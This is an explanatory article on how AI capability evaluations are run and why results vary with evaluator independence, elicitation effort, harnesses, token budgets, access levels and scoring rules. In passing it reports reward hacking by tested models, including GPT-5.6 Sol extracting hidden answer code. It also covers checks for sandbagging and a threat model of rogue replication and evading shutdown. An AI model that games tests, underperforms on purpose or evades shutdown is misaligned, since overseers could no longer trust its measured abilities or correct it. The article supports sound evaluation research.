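# Evaluator independence and competing teams in the assessment of AI capabilities

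## What a capability evaluation is and who carries it out

A capability evaluation is a test or set of tests meant to show what an AI system can do. The companies that train AI systems (the developers), governments, non-profit groups and academics all run them. Some cover ordinary skills, such as answering graduate-level science questions. The highest-stakes ones cover abilities that could do serious harm: helping with biological or chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and doing AI research with little human involvement.

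Other tests measure related things. A propensity evaluation measures how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, a safeguard test checks the protections around the model, and a human uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without the model.

A capability evaluation estimates what an AI system can do, and the result depends on the testers as well as the system. The testers pick the tasks, decide how hard to push the system and settle what counts as success. Their independence matters because they may work for the company whose product is under test. Independence means freedom from the developer's influence over an evaluator's selection, pay, methods, access, conclusions and publication. An evaluator may be largely independent in one of these areas and much less so in another.

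### From a claim to a decision

In November 2025 METR, a non-profit organisation that studies what AI systems can do without human help, published an evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model from OpenAI. METR recorded most of its choices, which makes the evaluation easy to follow.

METR wanted to know whether OpenAI's models, if they kept improving at their usual pace for six months, could bring about either of two dangers: a more than tenfold speed-up of AI researchers' work, or "rogue replication", in which a system acquires the resources it needs to run independently of people and evades shutdown. METR left out biological weapons, persuasion and sabotage inside the developer. Every evaluator has to decide what to include and exclude. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the ten governments and government bodies in the International Network for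 Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to do so before testing starts by writing a working definition of the ability in question and noting what it excludes.

The right setup for an evaluation depends on the kind of claim it supports. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about the most a system can do, how well its safeguards work, and how it compares with other systems. A fair comparison usually needs the same setup for every system, while a test of full ability needs whatever setup suits the system best.

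METR then chose 170 tasks, nearly all of them in software. Ninety came from HCAST, which covers cybersecurity, machine learning and general programming. The rest were the harder AI research problems of RE-Bench and a set of very short tasks that is mainly useful for measuring older models. METR has an estimate of how long each task takes a skilled person, based mostly on contractors who did the work. None of the tasks is itself a tenfold speed-up of research, so the evaluator has to argue that they are a fair proxy for one. The evaluator also chooses how many tasks to use, how hard they should be, and whether to risk using public ones that may be in the model's training data. The International Network points out that a team that wants automatic marking will also drift towards testing abilities that a machine can mark.

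A language model by itself only takes in text and returns text. To work through a programming job, it needs a harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions during a test. METR used its own harness and tried two others, including OpenAI's Codex. METR also did not know at first which version of the model was final. It received an early version on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 11 November it learned that the later version was final, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected that version and that it should ideally rerun its tests. What developers give evaluators varies between evaluations. For GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, METR (2026) lists the final version, a "railfree" version, access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up Codex.

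Evaluation also involves elicitation, which means getting a system to show its full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training, and which has no natural stopping point. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 32 million tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads and writes) for each attempt at a task, its largest budget up to then. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* adds other methods, including extra training on the subject being tested and ways around the safeguards that make a model refuse.

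Elicitation can also overstate a model's capabilities if the evaluator tunes the setup on the same tasks that later supply the score. The International Network recommends setting aside two to five tasks for free experimentation, using about 70–80% for tuning, and reserving the remaining 20–30% for the final score, with nobody looking at them until tuning is over. These shares are a rule of thumb, and a very large set of tasks would need a smaller share for tuning.

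Scoring often requires judgment. A program can check some answers, but others need a human expert or a second language model that grades against a written rubric. If a model does the grading, someone must compare its grades with human ones. Evaluators also have to decide how to handle reward hacking, where a system earns credit through a shortcut in the task or the scoring without doing the intended work. METR ran an automatic monitor over 385 attempts, and the monitor flagged 27. METR staff read those 27, judged 14 to be real cases of reward hacking, and marked them as failures.

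All these passes and failures then have to become one figure. METR's figure is the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. To find it, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If t is the time a person needs for a task, the curve gives the model's chance of success as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it came to 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 to 350 minutes. An evaluator who cares about reliability can read the same curve at 80%, which gives about 30 minutes. Neither number is the "real" one.

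Evaluators face the same sort of choice with simpler tests. If a system has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its average score on that problem is 10%. Under the pass@10 rule, which gives credit if any of ten attempts succeeds, its expected score is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The average suits a question about everyday use, while pass@10 is closer to the position of an attacker who can keep trying and can tell when an attempt has worked.

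The last step is to decide how much risk the results imply. METR projected the growth of OpenAI's time horizons forward, took a deliberately high estimate (13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026) and allowed a further margin, up to 20 hours. No test established how long a horizon either danger requires, but METR judged that even 20 hours would fall short, and concluded that the risk was very low unless progress broke sharply from the trend.

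Developers try to set thresholds for dangerous capabilities in advance. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, describes how companies identify capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without safeguards, test for them, and use the results to make decisions about safeguards or further development. In 2026, for example, OpenAI rated the cybersecurity capabilities of its GPT-5.6 models below "Critical", the highest level in its framework. It reported that in its tests the models could not autonomously carry out attacks from start to finish against well-defended targets.

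### Why "it can" is easier to show than "it cannot"

Completing a task shows that a system can do it, at least in that setting, but a failure shows only that the system failed with that harness, those prompts and that budget. For this reason, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe evaluation results as lower bounds in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Write S(e) for a system's true success rate under setup e, and suppose the claim concerns the best rate that any setup within some user's reach would achieve, C = max S(e). If the user could also reach the evaluator's setup, S(e) cannot exceed C, but the measurement sets no upper limit on C. An evaluator who has something the user lacks, such as a version of the model without its safeguards, can score above C.

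The lower bound also holds only if the successes are real. Reward hacking, answers remembered from training data, tuning on the test tasks and luck can all raise a score above what the system can do. A system that correctly answers 60% of a standard set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, as Barnett and Thiergart note, but that doesn't guarantee similar success on real tasks, which aren't drawn from that set.

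Before concluding from a failed test that a model cannot do something, an evaluator has to rule out other explanations for the failure. Much of METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about ruling these out. METR read failed attempts to see whether the tasks were broken, checked whether more tokens would have helped, and searched a sample of the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test, by the model or by those who trained it). It also obtained statements from OpenAI that it had not artificially suppressed relevant abilities and had shared any technique known to improve performance drastically. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. Its conclusion therefore rests partly on OpenAI's word, which readers could not have learned from a score alone.

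Developers can make this argument in several standard ways. They may show that a new model is weaker across the board than an older one already judged safe, or that it lacks a skill that an attack requires, such as laboratory technique. The most expensive method is to have novices act out a harmless version of the whole scenario, some with the model and some without, and compare how far they get. These methods are meant to avoid treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence, an error that the Frontier Model Forum identifies in its later report on third-party assessment.

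How much argument is needed depends on whether the concern is people misusing the system or the system acting on its own. Barnett and Thiergart accept that evaluators could in principle rule out a danger from misuse, provided they are better than any attacker at drawing out the system's abilities. They do not extend this to a system that acts on its own, because it might use abilities that no tester found.

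An underestimate is a result below what the system can do under the conditions the claim is about, and an overestimate is a result above it. A low score may accurately reflect what a novice can do with the system unaided and still badly understate what an expert team could do with it.

Underestimating and overestimating a model's abilities harm different people. If an evaluation underestimates a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model with weak safeguards or protect it too lightly against theft. This mostly harms outsiders, such as the victims of an attack or a government that had no warning. Overestimating a dangerous ability leads the developer to delay the release or restrict the model needlessly, and deprives users of a tool they could have used safely. Overestimating a useful ability harms the buyer, such as a hospital or an employer that relies on the estimate and ends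 up with a system that cannot do the job.

### The people who run the tests

Developers' own staff do much of the testing. They know the system best and can test versions of it that nobody else sees. But they also work for the company that wants to release the system. The Frontier Model Forum advises its members to separate the people who assess a model from the people who build it.

An outside evaluator is any tester who is not part of the developer. Contractors are outside evaluators whom the developer pays, often for knowledge it lacks, such as expertise in biology. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer's organization, with nearly the same access as an employee.

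METR, a non-profit evaluator, says on its web page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and tokens. The page lists fifteen published model evaluations from March 2023 to September 2026. METR carried out twelve of them in partnership with the developer. The other three, on the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement.

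Benchmark makers write standard tests for others to run, and may never work with the models being tested. They set the tasks, and often the scoring rules, in advance. The evaluator usually chooses the harness and budget, so two teams can report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark.

Government institutes are the newest group. Britain's institute dates its evaluation work from November 2023 and has been called the AI Security Institute since February 2025. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented a draft guide for comment in January 2026, and the International Network's guide builds on that draft. NIST also supplies tests through a voluntary programme that gives models blind data to work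 on, at first for image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026). The AI Security Institute stresses that state evaluators have the advantage of being able to bring national-security expertise to their tests.

What an outsider adds depends on what the developer brought it in to do. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three functions:

- **Confirmation** checks the developer's own work. The outsider may rerun the developer's tests, review whether they measure what they claim to, or examine the reasoning from results to conclusion.
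- **Robustness** means testing the same safety claim by different methods, which the outsider chooses.
- **Supplementation** lends the developer expertise or extra hands for its own assessment.

Rerunning an evaluation can expose a scoring bug that a document review would miss, but a faithful rerun repeats any flaw in the test's design, which a review can catch. METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fits the robustness category best because METR used its own tasks and harness. Supplementation helps the developer more than it checks the developer's work. A developer that hires ten biologists to write questions gets better questions, but nobody outside has yet examined its conclusion.

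### Red teams and blue teams

Some evaluations pit people against each other, using terms that come from the military. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, traces the terms to American war games, in which a blue team fought an enemy red team. The idea then spread to computer security, where a red team of skilled hackers imitates an attacker and tries to break into a particular network or building, while a blue team defends it.

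AI developers borrowed the term "red team" and use it more loosely. An AI red team usually tries to make a model produce something that its developer has forbidden, often without a blue team to oppose it. People also use "red-teaming" for elicitation, although bypassing a model's safeguards is a different task from finding out what the model can do. A model's safeguards may be strong or weak whether or not it has dangerous abilities.

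The terms "red team" and "blue team" mean something different in an auditing game. The red team prepares models with known hidden properties, and the blue team must find those properties without knowing which models have them. The game tests the evaluators, since the organisers know the right answer and can count how often the blue team reaches it.

In a rival assessment, two or more teams estimate the same capability separately or argue for opposed estimates. No team has to attack or defend anything. There is no answer key, so outsiders have only the estimates and the reasons for them to go on, and teams that agree may be right or may share a mistake.

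## How effort and access change the score

An evaluator's effort and the access the developer allows can change a score a great deal. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a summary of practice at Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), cites research estimating that the gain from elicitation is similar to that from training a model with five to twenty times more computing power. That figure is for elicitation in general, and on any one test the gain may be close to nothing or account for most of the score.

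For every method of elicitation except further training, evaluators need only send the model text and read its replies.

### Prompts and harnesses

Prompting takes the least time, often just a few hours. An evaluator can ask the model to plan first, to reason before each action, or to check its answer before submitting it. Building a harness can take weeks of programming.

Capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden string, the "flag", give the clearest record of how much effort and access can change a score. *InterCode* (2023) introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 such challenges from picoCTF, a practice site at high-school level. The original agent solved 40 of them with GPT-4. In March 2024 Google DeepMind reported 24 out of 81 for its Gemini 1.0 model, and that September EnIGMA, an agent with special interactive tools,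 solved 72 out of 100. In December Palisade Research, a group that studies AI systems' hacking abilities, reported 81 out of 85 in *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024).

The jump from 40% to 95% overstates the gain from better agents, because the models, the tasks and the number of attempts changed too. Turtayev and colleagues dropped 15 tasks, most of which needed unavailable internet resources, and gave their agent five attempts at each of the rest. In a fairer comparison from the same paper, GPT-4o with InterCode's simple agent solved 26 of the remaining 85 tasks with one attempt at each and 43 with ten. With Palisade's best design, the same model solved 79 with five attempts at each.

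Most of the improvements were mundane. Palisade showed the agent its full history instead of the last five steps, installed software that it kept trying to use, and allowed 30 turns instead of 10. It also had the agent plan early on and write out its reasoning before each action. The team then took the version that solved 81 tasks and undid the changes one at a time. Removing the planning step reduced the score to 78, while removing a feature that kept the agent's commands in a valid format had a larger effect, reducing it to 73.

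Turtayev and colleagues recount that Meta reported a 5% success rate on one class of software flaw in its security tests, and that Google's Project Zero raised it to 100% by redesigning the agent.

A harness that suits one model can hold back another. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on its simulated networks when the harness used compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long run to keep the information the model needs. OpenAI now asks evaluators to run its models at least once in its Codex harness. This guards against a poor harness, but it also makes outside evaluators rely on the developer's own tool.

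### Attempts and computing budget

A model in a good harness can keep working for a long time if the evaluator pays for it. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt, ten to a thousand times the usual budgets. They used compaction and let the models submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In one version, the software reported whether each answer was right, and in the other it only confirmed saving it. The team also drew on two earlier sets of cybersecurity results from UK AISI, where the lead author works.

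Repeated submission helped on every benchmark in the main experiment, but larger budgets helped much more in some subjects than in others. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that increasing the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an attack.

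Newer models also gain more from a large token budget than older ones, so a fixed budget can understate each new generation's capabilities by a wider margin. On UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the best models' 80% time horizon was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours with 50 million. The apparent rate of progress across the past year's models was also about 60% higher at the larger budget.

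These effects are large because longer tasks use more tokens. UK AISI found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. A token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. A human expert would need about 20 hours to break through one of UK AISI's simulated networks, and no model managed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

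A single run is cheap, but repeating runs makes testing expensive. In UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, runs with a 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At $10 a run, five attempts at each of 71 tasks (the size of UK AISI's main cybersecurity set) would cost about $3,550 per model. UK AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so each further gain of that size takes twice as many tokens as the one before.

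### Two honest evaluators and one threshold

UK AISI gives a hypothetical case of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. Suppose its developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that succeeds on at least 20% of attempts at a set of hard attack tasks. Two evaluators test the model with the same harness on the same 60 tasks, and each runs every task five times. The first allows 2 million tokens per attempt and counts 15 successes in 300. The second allows 50 million and counts 90.

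The first evaluator reports 5% and clears the model, while the second reports 30%, so the developer has to add safeguards. Neither evaluator has made a mistake. Repeating their tests would teach them little, since more runs at 2 million tokens, for example, would only make the 5% estimate more precise.

If the success rate rises in step with the logarithm of the budget, as it roughly did on UK AISI's tasks, then with T million tokens it is

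s(T) = 5% + 25% × ln(T/2) / ln(25)

This reaches 20% when T = 2 × 25^0.6, or about 14 million tokens, so any evaluator who allows fewer will clear the model.

Which estimate is better depends on which users the developer is worried about. At $10 a run and a 30% success rate, a success costs about $33, which almost any criminal could afford, so the second evaluator's figure is the relevant one for deliberate attacks. The first evaluator's figure may be closer for a casual user whose account has tight limits. If a developer sets a 20% threshold without specifying a budget, whoever picks the budget can determine whether the model crosses it. Developers sometimes supply an evaluator's tokens, so they could influence the budget without changing the test.

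### Fine-tuning and the risk of teaching the test

Fine-tuning means training a model further on chosen examples. It takes data, skilled staff and computing time, and the evaluator needs either the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) or a fine-tuning service run by the developer. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) argues that fine-tuning gives a more reliable upper estimate of what a model can do, partly because it can reveal hidden abilities, but does not quantify the gain. The paper describes fine-tuning as especially valuable for evaluating models that users can fine-tune themselves, such as those with public weights.

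Fine-tuning a model before testing it carries the greatest risk of overestimating its abilities. A model that solves security problems after training on hundreds of similar ones may have learned the skill from the evaluator's training. The result is still relevant if attackers could do the same training, but if the developer keeps the weights secure and offers no fine-tuning, outsiders cannot use the version that was tested.

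Prompts and harnesses can cause a milder form of the same problem. Turtayev and colleagues at Palisade improved their InterCode-CTF agent by studying its failures on the same 85 tasks used for the final score, so its 95% score probably overstates how well it would do on new tasks of the same kind. They also suspected that some answers were in the models' training data, because an agent sometimes offered the flag from a different task. When they told the agent to submit flags without solving anything, it got nine right. Seven of those took only a turn or two and looked easy to guess. The team could not determine whether the training data contained the answers, but still believed that most of the improvement was real.

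### Protocols for elicitation

Evaluators have tried to standardise all this so that a score depends less on who happened to run the test. METR published an early set of guidelines when GPT-4 was still an obvious reference model. An evaluator following them would:

1. Give the model basic training in following instructions and using tools, supply the best harness available, and keep whichever version performs best.
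2. Run it on practice tasks and sort the failures. "Spurious" failures, such as refusals, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. "Real" failures, such as bad reasoning about a technical concept, have no obvious fix. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on one task and may hurt on another.
3. Fix the spurious failures, work on the others, and repeat until the major types are dealt with, or until the five biggest are and new ones keep appearing.
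4. Move to separate test tasks. Repair any spurious failure there too, or count the run as a success, but let real failures stand.
5. Look for signs of overfitting or memorised answers, and check the whole procedure on a reference model.
6. Explain why the remaining runs failed, and declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically.

METR designed the fourth step to err towards a higher score because it wanted to estimate what users or thieves could achieve with moderate extra work, without requiring the evaluator to do all of that work first. Counting a repaired run as a success assumes the model would have finished the task once the obstacle was gone, which may not be true. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its advice as informed guesswork.

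UK AISI's protocol is a checklist for its own researchers. Before the main experiment, they choose a baseline and a type of analysis, and run a pilot. They then fix glaring failures, check that the model uses its tools properly, and work through prompting techniques that might help. Throughout this work, they keep test answers out of anything the model learns from. Afterwards, they record what worked and what failed in a common format so that colleagues don't repeat the work. UK AISI also relates the results to attackers with different levels of technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. It treats the more creative parts of the work as norms that are still evolving.

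The International Network also advises evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate any large gap, because the company that hosts a model may serve it in a degraded form.

Evaluators cannot use a checklist to confirm that they have found everything a model can do. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question", and METR proposed testing it by asking another team to try to beat the score.

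### Inviting outsiders to try

Palisade did much the same in public. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes two hacking competitions in March 2025 in which outside teams could enter AI agents alongside human players.

The first, AI vs. Humans, offered 20 challenges over 48 hours and a prize pool of $7,500. Palisade aimed to set the difficulty so that its own agent, which used the design that scored 95% on InterCode-CTF, would solve about half of the challenges. That agent solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. The best AI agent came 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams and the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

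The second competition, Cyber Apocalypse, had 62 challenges and more than 8,000 human teams. The best AI agent, a security start-up's CAI, solved 20 challenges and came 859th, roughly in the top 10%. Palisade's three agents solved five, three and two. About two-thirds of the challenges required players to interact with external machines, which Palisade had not designed its harness to do.

Petrov and Volkov credit the crowd for the strong results in the first competition. But one of Palisade's own entries, the off-the-shelf programming agent Claude Code with a suitable prompt, also solved 19 challenges. A single team could have reached the top score by trying more than one agent. The second competition is better evidence against relying on one in-house team, because Palisade alone would have reported 8%, while an outside team got 32%. However, this was only one outside team, and the comparison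 between agents was not controlled.

The results also show that a score can carry over poorly to new tasks. The agent design that solved 95% of InterCode-CTF solved 70% of the challenges in the first competition and 3% in the second. These challenges differed in difficulty and set-up, so the drop does not measure overfitting.

The prize money attracted a lot of work, most of it at the entrants' own expense. CAI's developers had spent about 500 hours on their harness, so even the whole prize pool would have paid them only $15 an hour. Another entrant also solved 19 challenges after only 17 hours of work. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build hacking agents, and none accepted, although CAI's developers volunteered. A government that needs an answer by a deadline could not count on such volunteers, and an AI developer may not want to give the public access to an unreleased model.

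Later that year, *GPT-5 at CTFs* (Reworr, Petrov and Volkov, 2025) reported that GPT-5 came 25th in one of the year's hardest competitions, placing it between teams ranked third and seventh in the world. The organisers had written new challenges, so GPT-5 could not have memorised the answers. A stronger model and better elicitation could both have contributed to the result.

### What access allows an evaluator to find

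Skill and money help an evaluator only if they have access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish black-box access, in which an evaluator can only query the model and read its output, from white-box access, in which the evaluator can also inspect and change the model's internal workings, with grey-box access in between. They propose three levels of access that combine these types with the information and time evaluators receive.

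| Level | What the evaluator gets | Errors still likely |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box queries, including to a version without safety training; the model's raw reasoning; basic information; at least 20 business days | Misses abilities that appear only after fine-tuning or with unusual prompts |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and details of the developer's test methods | Misses problems that show only in the model's internal workings |
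| AL3 | Adds those internal workings, custom training methods and the developer's full test reports; more than 20 business days | Fewest missed abilities, but the model may change before release |

Refusal and inability can look the same in a score. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 tasks and solves 30 of the other 60. Its score is 30%, or 50% if the evaluator leaves out the refusals. Neither figure gives its true ability, because the tasks it refused may be harder or easier than the rest. This is why even AL1 includes a "helpful-only" model, a version not trained to refuse harmful requests. Raw reasoning also helps an evaluator tell whether a model is unwilling or unable to answer.

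An evaluator without a helpful-only model has weaker options. It can try to get around the model's refusals, which takes time and may not work on every task, or search the records for refusals afterwards. The International Network says there is no robust way to avoid unintended refusals. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report how many results were affected by refusals.

Nobody can try every possible input in black-box testing, so the result depends heavily on the evaluator's skill with prompts. AL2 reduces that dependence, and Charnock and colleagues think developers could offer it now. The objection is security. Even the word probabilities a model returns can help someone work out its size and design, and an evaluator who tests several companies' models might carry knowledge from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues answer that developers can keep the weights on their own servers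 and control what evaluators see, as companies in other industries do with auditors. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model, so the case for AL3 rests on work with open models.

Developers have often given less time than even AL1 calls for. Outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Charnock and colleagues. A team can run its existing tests in a week, but it will struggle to build new ones or repeat those that went wrong. A one-week window would have closed before METR heard of the possible bug in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

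Short evaluation windows can also produce overestimates, because an evaluator may not have time to check whether a surprising success was real. Deeper access makes up for some of the lost time. For example, an evaluator who can see word probabilities can get a precise estimate from fewer runs. Extra documents help less, because a team with one week is unlikely to have time to read them.

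## How scoring rules and test conditions change the estimate

Two evaluators can have the same access and budget, collect the same runs and still publish different figures. They may disagree about how reliable a success has to be, which attempts count, or how much credit to give a half-finished task. Some of these choices can change an estimate by a factor of ten or more, and often more than one option is defensible.

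### A horizon at 50% or at 80%

METR's time horizon shows this well because one fitted curve contains a whole range of figures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They ran each model about eight times on each task. Written in terms of the odds of success, their logistic curve is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (ln h − ln t)

As before, p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t, and h is the 50% horizon. Each doubling of task length lowers the odds by the same proportion. At 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so ln 4 = β × ln(h / t), and the 80% horizon is

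t = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For any other success rate, (1 − p)/p takes the place of 1/4.

METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, had a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%, though it has since enlarged its set of tasks and corrected the fit. The ratio of the two horizons is about 10.7, which gives a slope of β = ln 4 / ln 10.7, or about 0.585, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by a third. The same curve gives about 7 minutes at 90% and about 7 seconds at 99%. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they would need many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

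The threshold can also change which model looks better. At 50%, Opus 4.5 was well ahead of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, but at 80% Opus 4.5 was slightly behind, with 27 minutes against 32. The two fitted curves cross at tasks of about 46 minutes. Neither ranking is secure, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

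A programmer who checks every result and can try again may care most about the 50% horizon, while a company that plans to run the system unattended needs a much higher success rate. The choice of threshold has less effect on the estimated speed of progress. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days compared with every 207 days for 50% horizons.

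Results on very short tasks can also distort the estimate for long ones. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, so an occasional silly failure there counts heavily in the fit and flattens the whole curve. METR (2026) tested this on Claude Opus 4.6 by counting every task under 15 minutes as a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. Using other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised their 80% horizons by up to 100%.

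*How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, cites the older example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The model succeeded on almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, but its 50% horizon was 59 minutes because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours. The critique objects to drawing large conclusions from 14 tasks. METR's own analysis partly supports this objection, since it attributes more uncertainty to the choice of tasks than to the choice of curve, often a factor of two in either direction.

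The estimate also depends on whose working time sets the length of a task. On a small set of repairs to METR's own software, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models did about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times. Horizons also vary by subject. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) puts those for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software.

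METR published its newer measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update adds longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them judged none useful. No program could have scored that task, so the result depends on what METR's staff consider useful.

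### Three horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on the rule for reward hacking, which METR calls cheating here. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had run in the same harness, and calculated the 50% horizon in three ways:

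| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not stated |

The gaps come from how evaluators score runs in which the model cheats. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it without cheating in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator drops those runs, and 70% if they count as successes. If the same thing happens across the longest tasks, the curve under the last two rules can reach 50% only beyond the longest task tested.

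Each rule depends on an assumption that the runs cannot confirm. A model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, so counting the run as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the runs avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

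METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. Two of them exceed 16 hours, and METR regards its tasks as too short to give reliable results above that length. It believed the amount of cheating could depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks, so even the 11.3-hour figure might have changed under slightly different instructions.

METR still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and would not enable fully automated AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion may well be right, but it depends partly on the developer's figures because METR's own were inconclusive.

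### One model in two harnesses

A dispute over ARC-AGI-3 concerned the conditions of the test, which comes from ARC Prize, an organisation that builds tests of general reasoning. The benchmark puts a model into unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions and scores it by comparing the number of actions it needs with the number people needed. Humans can solve every game, but OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average human tester scored 48% under this rule.

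In July 2026 OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* argued that the official harness had lowered its models' scores. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after every action and, when the record grew too long, dropped its oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and compacted the record instead of cutting it. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products and recommended that anyone comparing models rely on tests that use them.

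ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores on the semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
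|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best scores were 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. These came from different effort settings, but that explains little of the gap, because with the adapter and no reasoning effort Astra still scored 34 points above its best Standard result. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

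OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claimed that the model "saturates" the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize accepted both scores as measures of different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built. ARC Prize will publish both scores from now on. It believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to manage with the Standard harness, and it did not claim that Astra was an AGI.

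OpenAI has the stronger argument about what customers can expect, since they use the model with those features switched on. ARC Prize has a good reason to keep the plainer harness as well, because without a common test any developer could blame a poor result on the wrong settings. However, the same interface may not affect every model equally, since a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more than one trained to write good notes. The adapter also has a drawback, because ARC Prize cannot read the reasoning it carries forward.

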